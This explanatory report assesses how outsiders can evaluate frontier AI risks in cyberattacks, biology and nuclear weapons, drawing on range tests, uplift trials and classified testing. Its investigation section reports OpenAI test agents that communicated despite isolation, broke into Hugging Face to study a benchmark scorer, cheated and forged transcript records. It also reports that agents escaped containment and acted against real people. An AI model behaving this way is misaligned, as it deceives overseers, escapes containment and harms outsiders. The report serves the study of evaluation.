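On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers consulted the NCSC and, unlike in The Last Ones, did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

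Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median cost of $429, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The quickest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

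Twelve successes out of 12 fit a true success rate anywhere from about 74% upwards, so more attempts would probably not change the conclusion much. Changes to the test might, for three reasons:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords.
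- The network had automated defences but no security team, no cloud systems and no real users.

Because of the safeguards and the setup error, the models look more dangerous in the tests than the public version would be in an outside attacker's hands. The small network could have made the test harder or easier, since it gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test may be able to do more than the test required. The results can set a minimum for the models' ability, but not for the damage they would do to a defended company.

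All these limits are public. An outsider can weigh them without knowing what the NCSC told the designers.

### Government and private results on the same model

GPT-6 Astra allows a direct comparison because OpenAI also worked with Irregular, a private security company, to test it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of tasks. In the largest, FrontierCyber, the model has to attack current software and hardware with no planted flaws.

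| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (simulated company network) | AISI | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| FrontierCyber (real software and hardware) | Irregular | 34 of 226 challenges | 86 of 226 challenges |
| CyScenarioBench (attacks with many stages) | Irregular | 27% average success | 59% average success |
| Short tasks on avoiding detection | Irregular | 51% average success | 52% average success |

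Both testers found a large improvement from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at getting into systems but no better at avoiding detection, at least in short tasks. Zero Energy could not measure detection because nobody was watching that network.

Irregular's difficulty ratings are less convincing. It sorts FrontierCyber's challenges by how hard it expects them to be, but GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" ones and only 30% of the "Medium" ones. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the top group. These may be beyond the models, or some of the products may have no flaw to find.

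The testers seem to disagree about well-protected targets. According to Thesis9, AISI said its results support OpenAI's decision to rate its newest models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework, because the models had carried out a new attack on a "hardened" target. But Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

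Both could be right. Jackson and colleagues, who collected the thresholds in AI companies' safety policies, show that a model could meet OpenAI's "Critical" level either by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when told only the goal, or by finding working exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems. AISI's test is about the first condition, and Irregular's is about something closer to the second. A company network may also have a flaw in how its products are connected even if each one is secure.

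The word "hardened" has no fixed meaning in OpenAI's policy, so two competent testers can interpret it differently. Meta's policy is easier to test because one of its thresholds refers to a company-sized network that follows best practice, such as installing every update and requiring a second proof of identity at login. An evaluator could build that network and test a model against it.

Government and private measurements also agree on the trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI found its estimates consistent with those of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR had found that AI's software engineering ability was doubling about every 4.2 months. After testing GPT-5.5, AISI concluded that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in skills such as programming, according to The Decoder's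 *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, outsiders who follow public programming tests will often have early warning of better hacking.

There appears to be no public case in which a classified cyber test overturned the conclusion of an open one. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a government might keep such a result secret, and the NSA has published no scores from its classified benchmark. But the public statements of agencies with access to classified intelligence are consistent with the open tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now, which is advice that someone who had read only AISI's results could have given. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands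 a response* says that progress in AI changes the calculation of risk for every organisation.

In April, Mythos Preview failed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial plant, but by May it had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. This is the clearest public example of a test changing a verdict, and it involved no secret information. A state that relied on the April result would have been wrong within weeks because the result was out of date.

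### People with and without AI

Tests on a range measure what a model can do by itself, but the uplift in the earlier risk estimate is how much a model helps a person. To measure uplift, AISI commissioned RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to run a randomised trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. About half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

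Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, found that AI helped little with three complete attacks. Almost nobody finished the two harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, the success rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI. The difference in speed and most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant.

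A trial of this size can miss a real effect. Suppose 7 of 25 novices succeed with AI and 2 of 25 succeed without it. The gap is 20 percentage points, but even if AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in seven. Reliably detecting an effect that large would take several times as many participants. Classified information about attackers would not make up for having too few.

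AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave people basic skills or the motivation to continue. Because of safeguards, the model refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times.

The trial is already a poor guide to current models. In January 2026, a novice had to understand the model's advice and carry it out. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy given only a high-level goal and about $168 of computing. If its safeguards were off, a novice's lack of skill would matter much less.

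A trial also takes much longer than a range test. This one ran for about four months, and RAND published the results four months later. By then, AISI had reported that Mythos Preview could finish The Last Ones alone. State officials who need a quick answer about a new model would do better to start with a range test, then use trials to learn which groups of attackers gain most.

### What METR learned from OpenAI's records

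In July 2026, some of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the non-profit METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

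They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, established several things that nobody could have learned from outside the company:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
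- Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and began looking for ways to cheat.
- They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents had created while experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer.

The false records came from small tests, but they complicate CAISI's practice of reading transcripts to catch cheating, because an evaluator now also has to check whether the transcript is accurate.

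The investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their transcripts, which helped them estimate how much data was missing. On their first visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. These changed the investigators' understanding considerably. For example, they had thought a term the agents often used was the name of a project phase, but it was an agent's name.

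OpenAI's conditions limited what the investigators could find. They agreed with the company on seven questions, which did not include how well the safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone or whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed only thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. The investigators could not run the main model involved, to which OpenAI had closed off access. They also could not check OpenAI's own report, which they did not see before it was published.

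The investigators also acknowledge a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction but not their main conclusions. They also say OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes.

Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, but found them "often-unreliable". The agents missed some transcripts with false records, so the true share is probably somewhat above 7%.

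None of this work required a security clearance. It did require permission, data and a lot of computing power from OpenAI, which decided how much of each the investigators got. Without that data, an intelligence agency would have known less about the agents' motives than the three investigators from non-profits did.

### The danger and cost of testing

The Hugging Face break-in was itself a testing accident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. AISI also had an accident when it gave agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people.

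AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that AISI could resume most of its work after restricting internet access, monitoring tests as they run and reconsidering how it designs them. The NCSC supported AISI in making these changes.

The need for containment is a more convincing reason to involve the security services than the need for classified intelligence. A small state office or non-profit that ran GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would have to contain it, and even a government institute had failed to contain earlier models. But the NCSC's help here was with security engineering, which private companies also sell.

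The other obstacle is the money and time needed to build test ranges. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to Thesis9. AISI expected it to remain difficult for a while, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. A state would have to pay for a new range every few months, or share one with others.

### Tests on industrial control systems

An attack on a waterworks usually has two parts. The attacker first gets into ordinary office computers (information technology, or IT), then has to reach the computers that open valves and run pumps (operational technology, or OT) and use them to cause damage. Most AI tests cover only the first part.

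AISI's "Cooling Tower" range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It is the only control-system test for which AISI has published widely reported scores on the newest generation of models. Mythos Preview failed it in April after getting stuck in the office network, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model never reached the control-system tasks, so the failure did not show whether it could do them. Its success in 3 of 10 attempts a few weeks later shows that it could do them at least sometimes, on a simulated plant.

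Three successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. They also come from one model attacking one imaginary plant. Real plants differ in age, equipment and layout far more than office networks do.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes exercises between AI attackers and AI defenders, including one that models two critical-infrastructure organisations. The defenders make these exercises more realistic than attacks on an undefended network. But the researchers measured success by the number of machines the attacker took over, and taking over a water company's computers does not always interrupt its water supply.

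Suppose a model gets into a utility's office network in 90% of attempts, reaches the control system in half of those, and then keeps the pumps off long enough to cut the supply in 20% of the cases where it gets that far. The overall chance of cutting the supply is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9%. If the staff can run the pumps by hand, the 20% might fall to 2% and the overall chance to 0.9%. No AI benchmark includes whether the staff can do this, though it would change the risk tenfold.

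| Missing fact | Why it matters | Who usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| How the office network connects to the control system | Decides whether a break-in can reach the equipment | The utility and the contractors who built the system |
| Which equipment is old or lacks updates | Old equipment may be easy to attack even without AI | The utility and its maintenance companies |
| Whether staff can run the plant by hand | Limits the damage | The plant's operators |
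| How quickly staff would notice an intruder | Decides how much time the attacker has | The utility and its security provider |

Intelligence agencies may learn some of this from investigations, but they have no routine reason to know whether the night shift at a small waterworks has practised running the plant by hand. An AI evaluator with a clearance would still have to ask the waterworks. A state regulator may be better placed than either to find out, because it already inspects utilities and can require answers.

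British public bodies have begun using AI models to find weaknesses in their own systems. AISI had several models search a copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes over two weeks, and it found and fixed several real problems. The government's cyber coordination centre ran a similar trial with AISI's help, which it describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Neither trial involved a power station, but a utility could run the same kind of test on a copy of its own network. The results would be more relevant than any score from a test on an imaginary plant, and the utility would not have to give outsiders its network plans.

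### What the classified files would add

Intelligence agencies might hold secrets relevant to these tests: which tools hostile hackers use, which software flaws the public doesn't know about, and which networks hackers have already entered.

Knowing what tools hostile hackers have would improve estimates of what attackers can do without AI, but the NCSC has already published the main point about criminals. It said in November that none of the weaknesses in recent AI-assisted attacks were new, and that the AI agents' tools gave attackers nothing a typical hacker could not already get. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

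State hackers matter more for infrastructure, but they are harder to assess from public sources. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a figure from Horne that outsiders could not have worked out, because tracing an attack to a government often takes intelligence. The figure is evidence of who is attacking, but not of how much AI helps them. If a state's hackers already succeed against most utilities, a better model might barely improve their chances, though it could let them attack more utilities at once.

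The NCSC says its forecast to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, draws on classified intelligence as well as industry knowledge and academic work. The Record reported an NCSC assessment that attackers are "highly likely" to use AI tools against known weaknesses in ageing infrastructure technology by 2028. Readers can't tell how much the secret sources contributed to this forecast, but it would not surprise anyone who had followed the public tests. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* recommends spending more on replacing and securing old systems, which utilities can do without reading any intelligence.

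Undisclosed flaws would help evaluators grade models. When Irregular asks a model to attack a current product and the model finds nothing, Irregular may not know whether the model missed a flaw or there was none. ExploitGym had a related problem, because some of its tasks turned out to be impossible. An agency that knew of 20 undisclosed flaws in a product could give the model that product and count how many it found. If it found 5, the agency would know it had missed the other 15, whereas outsiders can only estimate what a model misses. The agency would also learn whether criminals with the same model were likely to find the flaws it was keeping for its own use.

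Outsiders can test a model on software flaws that researchers discovered after its training ended, or on flaws that a software company has found but not yet announced. Both are plentiful in 2026 because AI tools are finding so many flaws. They are only a partial substitute for the flaws that an intelligence agency has hidden for years. They may be easier to find, so these tests could overstate how much a model finds.

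Knowledge of existing break-ins would help an evaluator choose where a test should begin. Because of the setup error in Zero Energy, the models started roughly where an attacker would be after getting inside the network. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. The outside score is relevant to an attacker who still has to break in, and the inside score to one like Volt Typhoon, which was already in the Littleton utility's network. Evaluators already know from public warnings that they should test both. Intelligence agencies may know which other utilities Volt Typhoon has entered, but those utilities need that information more urgently than AI evaluators do.

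## Can outsiders measure how much AI helps with biological attacks?

Researchers can't test a biological attack by carrying it out, as an evaluator can with a hacking attempt on a test network, so they use harmless tasks that require some of the same knowledge or skill. For example, someone who can grow human cells and get them to produce a harmless virus has learned part of what it takes to make a dangerous one.

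A harmless stand-in task covers only part of the path to an attack, and it may be easier or harder than the real thing. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, presents three computer tasks in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* as "proxy steps" that make up part of that path. All the models it tested beat the median human expert. One task was to write instructions for a laboratory robot. Chan and colleagues report that researchers then ran one OpenAI model's scripts on a real robot, which assembled the DNA correctly in three experiments. So a computer test can sometimes be checked against a physical result, at least for a single step.

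### From written questions to the laboratory

| Type of test | What happens | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | A model answers exam questions about biology | Whether anyone could use the knowledge |
| Troubleshooting tests | A model works out why an experiment failed, and researchers compare its score with experts' scores | Whether a beginner would know what to ask |
| Planning trials | People write plans with and without AI, and experts grade them | Whether the plans would work |
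| Laboratory trials | People carry out harmless experiments with and without AI | Dangerous agents, and everything outside the laboratory |

Models have done very well on troubleshooting. The best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, requires picking out every correct statement from a list, so even specialists score low. Virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own areas. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them, according to METR (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 58%.

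A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but the company may have trained it to withhold it. *BioTIER* (2026) measures which biological topics models refuse to discuss. A state assessing a product's danger would need both results, because a capable model that reliably refuses may help an attacker less than a weaker one that answers everything.

### The first planning trials

The first controlled trials, in 2024, tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack on paper. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to work with the internet alone or with the internet and an AI model. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large in about 64% of such experiments. OpenAI's trial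 of GPT-4 had 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, which was also not statistically significant.

The RAND trial had only 15 teams, so it could have missed a large effect, and it used models from the summer of 2023. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest.

### Novices at a computer

Later trials gave participants much better models and more time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested two groups of people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The first group, ten people without a science background, answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with several AI models. The second group, 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer computer tasks, each with only one of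 these two setups. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

The study's main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer. The share of correct answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.5 times as many.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
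|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Not compared here | 25% | 33% |

The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. But novices with AI did much better than those without it.

The only test on which AI did not help was a long virology task, where people with the internet alone scored 58% and people with AI scored 53%, a difference that was not significant. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on, and they think this removed most of the advantage AI would have given, which was in finding the method. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this task, so the explanation is uncertain. If it is right, much of what AI gave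 these novices was quick access to public science.

About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Few public studies have had people do laboratory work, and most of those were short or had ten or fewer participants. The largest trial so far comes from Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

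The participants worked in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks used harmless materials to model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The AI companies' safety filters were off, so the trial measured what the models could do without them.

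The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI therefore made no detectable difference to the main result, but three other findings suggest that it gave some help:

- In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded and 55% of the internet group did. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, and this gap was statistically significant.
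- At 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group got through.
- A model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues did the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a moderate effect, a doubling of the odds of finishing.

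Specialists also overestimated both how easy the lab work would be and how much AI would help. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. Their combined forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. These errors are a reason to be cautious about risk estimates that rest on expert judgement alone, including that of experts with clearances.

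The trial also bears on Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk, described earlier. Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, had considered an AI system that raised the chance of making a known virus from 1% to 11% among people with science and engineering degrees. For the three central tasks, the upper end of the pooled analysis's range was a 2.35-fold increase, far below elevenfold. The mid-2025 models were probably not yet the system Righetti had in mind, but the trial doesn't settle whether today's models are.

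Some limits apply whichever models the participants use. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps and let participants do the tasks separately. They warn against concluding from the results that a participant could set up a laboratory or finish a whole project alone.

The trial used machines that counted cells and read DNA to determine who had succeeded. Secrecy was not the difficulty, because classified information would not have changed those measurements. The trial's advisory board included national security experts, who reviewed the ethical risks of publication.

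### Why test scores and laboratory results disagree

It seems hard to reconcile a model beating 94% of virologists on a test with AI help leaving novices no more likely to finish their tasks. Part of the disagreement comes from how the gains were measured. The fourfold gain at a computer and the 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory come from different people, tasks and statistics, and Chan and colleagues advise against comparing such estimates directly. But there are also real reasons for computer and laboratory results to differ.

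**Novices don't get everything out of the model.** Experts write test questions in precise technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In the computer trial, novices with AI scored 25% on the molecular biology test, while the best model working alone scored 49%. People in the laboratory trial had the same trouble, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine.

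**Some skills are hard to learn from text.** Biologists call such practical know-how tacit knowledge. Danzig thought the head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme lacked this "hands-on feel". Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

**Small error rates add up over a long task.** Suppose a model gives good advice 90% of the time, and an experiment depends on ten pieces of advice. If the user can't spot mistakes, the chance of getting through all ten without an error is about 35% (0.9^10). The model would still score 90% on a test that marks each answer separately.

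How much each of these contributes matters for predicting the next generation of models, since better advice would fix the third problem but not the second. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalyzes the Active Site records for SecureBio and RAND. It covers one task, joining pieces of DNA, in which participants first had to choose the right materials and method at a computer.

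Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right. When Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks, they found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56, so the original count made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

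By this count, 31 of the 48 people who started the task and failed had already made a mistake at the computer. Some of the 31 would have failed later anyway, and the 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful in general. But the models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect a new trial to show more uplift.

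Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article that draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. They also work at SecureBio, so their article and the reanalysis are not fully independent opinions. The trial gives their view mixed support. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard, but very few people in either group completed the central tasks.

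### What developers and their outside experts found in 2026

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. AI companies release models much faster than that, so they mostly rely on planning trials and expert judgement.

*Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report, describes two planning trials the company ran on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In a virology trial, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their plans, compared with 6.6 for those using the previous model, and nobody produced a complete plan. In a second trial, on catastrophic scenarios, graders judged no plan to be both much improved by AI and likely to succeed. The virology trial showed a clear improvement over the previous model, but comparing the two models doesn't measure how much either one helps beyond what people can do with the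 internet alone.

In September, Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemistry to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time and 4 means it matched a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No specialist has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. With so few raters, one unusual opinion can change the overall result, and the disagreement among the chemists is evidence that the scale is hard to apply.

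In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease in 16 hours. Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, ran the exercise with Anthropic, and independent experts graded the plans. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the plant-disease specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model.

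The exercise had no group without AI, so it could not measure how much the model contributed, but its results suggest that AI helps trained scientists work in neighbouring fields. Specialists noticed problems that the model missed. Anthropic found more generally that users who could challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but says it is hard to be fully confident that the model can. It judges that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts someone would need to create a new weapon. When it released Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic was less certain that the model could not replace such experts. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced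 attackers.

Reflection, another AI company, instead compared two models. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Two outside specialists helped the evaluation firm Nemesys Insights write the marking criteria. The trial covered a single virus, and Reflection treats it as one piece of evidence among several. Laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

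Comparing Beam with K3 makes sense when deciding whether to release Beam, because attackers can already use K3. But a series of such comparisons could miss a large total increase. If each of three successive models helps 1.3 times as much as the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the third gives 2.2 times the help available at the start. Evaluators therefore also need a group that uses only the internet.

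### Uplift for whom?

A single uplift figure for "AI and biology" would mislead anyone who had to act on it. Chan and colleagues recommend separate results for each kind of user, and separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, practical work and recovery from failure. In some tasks, they expect novices to gain less than people with some university biology, who can ask more precise questions. Experts may gain mainly speed and breadth. Someone who already works with dangerous materials in a laboratory is a special case, because they may need neither access nor much advice.

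The public evidence is very uneven. AI helps novices a great deal with computer-based tasks, but 2025 models helped them little in the laboratory. Trained biologists seem to get useful help with subjects close to their own, but there is hardly any public evidence on how much AI helps experts with practical work. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay by one of the Active Site trial's leaders, says that researchers should start piloting trials of how much AI helps experts now, because these will be much harder to design and run. Outsiders have no trial of how much AI helps state weapons programmes, and no realistic way to recruit participants for one.

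### Which gaps come from secrecy?

| What outside evaluators lack | Main reason | Would a clearance supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished research on how dangerous agents behave | Classification | Partly |
| What state weapons programmes learned | Classification | Partly |
| Which groups want a biological weapon | Classification, and incomplete intelligence | Partly |
| Experiments with dangerous agents | Law, ethics and safety | No, because a laboratory also needs legal permission and secure facilities |
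| Enough participants in laboratory trials | Staff, time and money | No |
| Trials of experts doing practical work | Nobody has designed a good one | No |
| New models without safeguards, and full test records | Companies control them | No |
| An agreed level of uplift that should cause alarm | Experts have not settled on one | No |

Trials are scarce more for lack of skilled people than for lack of money, according to a GovAI essay, and people who can run a long experiment day to day are especially hard to find. The essay recommends a laboratory trial every six months. It also notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate how much AI would help a real attacker, who might be more motivated than a paid volunteer but would have to work in secret.

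Companies' control of information is a separate obstacle. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, which seldom show the exact conditions of a test or whether a company held back bad results. Some evaluators do get access before release. SecureBio has carried out several biosecurity assessments this way, including one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

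Without an agreed threshold, two evaluators could accept the same result and reach opposite conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* proposes counting help with attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties, while OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus even on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice.

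Decision-makers can act without a precise measurement by taking precautions whenever they cannot rule out a danger. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer be confident that the model would not help people with basic scientific training. A state could adopt the same rule without any secret information. But the rule becomes less useful as models improve. Zhang, whose master's project proposed the threat-actor profiles, quotes Anthropic's warning in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". If no new model can pass, the rule no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, and the decision depends on how good the safeguards are.

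### Open science or cleared laboratories?

Some researchers think public evidence is already enough to judge the danger from novices. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded from open sources that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The Active Site results point to a smaller effect for models of the same year. Both sides argued from public material, and a better trial could settle much of the disagreement. The question for novices is mostly whether ordinary people can follow advice and master basic techniques, which harmless experiments measure directly.

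The opposing position is that only cleared laboratories can judge whether a model's advice would work for the most dangerous agents. Outside graders rely on published science, which may be wrong or incomplete on the points that weapons programmes studied in secret. Stand-ins also provide little evidence about what happens after the laboratory work. Anthropic has had similar doubts about one of its own automated tests, on designing DNA, which might reject approaches that would work and pass some that would not, and it plans to stop using that test.

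The federal government has begun to build tests that use classified chemical and biological datasets. This work, by CAISI and the national laboratories, builds on a 2024 memorandum between the Commerce and Energy Departments, and CSET has urged them to continue. In such a test, scientists could ask a model on a secure computer questions with secret answers and count how many it gets right. That score, which an outside evaluator cannot produce, would show whether the model knew or could work out things that the open literature does not contain.

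A classified dataset helps evaluators mark a model's answers, but it does not show what a person could do with them. A model might score highly on the classified questions and still leave a novice unable to grow cells. To measure how much a model helps novices, a cleared laboratory would still have to recruit volunteers and run a trial for weeks, as Active Site did. A cleared laboratory has the greatest advantage when assessing the help a model gives to attackers who already have the skills, such as a state programme or a group with trained scientists, because the quality of the advice may decide whether they succeed.

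A cleared laboratory could also find out how much outsiders are missing by giving, say, 20 models both a public test and a classified one. If the two tests ranked the models in almost the same order, a state could rely on the public test for most purposes. If a few models did far better on the classified questions than their public scores predicted, outsiders would know that they needed help. The laboratory could publish how closely the rankings agreed without disclosing any questions, but no such comparison appears to be public.

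## What does the federal government test in secret, and can anyone check it?

Biologists can use harmless experiments to measure how much an AI model helps someone in a laboratory. An outsider testing models on nuclear weapons would have trouble even writing the questions. Most secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it exists. Lawyers call this information "born classified". An evaluator without a clearance who wrote an accurate answer key on weapon design might be creating restricted information.

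The government has never fully tested this rule against private citizens. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author had used unclassified sources. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An auditor could argue that the rule doesn't apply to work based entirely on public sources, but few would want to test that argument in court.

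Nuclear weapons are the best example for people who argue that outsiders can't judge AI risks. Outsiders know that building one takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which no chatbot can supply. But they can't tell whether a model's answer to a hard question about weapon design is right.

### A filter for nuclear questions

To get around this problem, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous information out of them. The post includes none of their findings.

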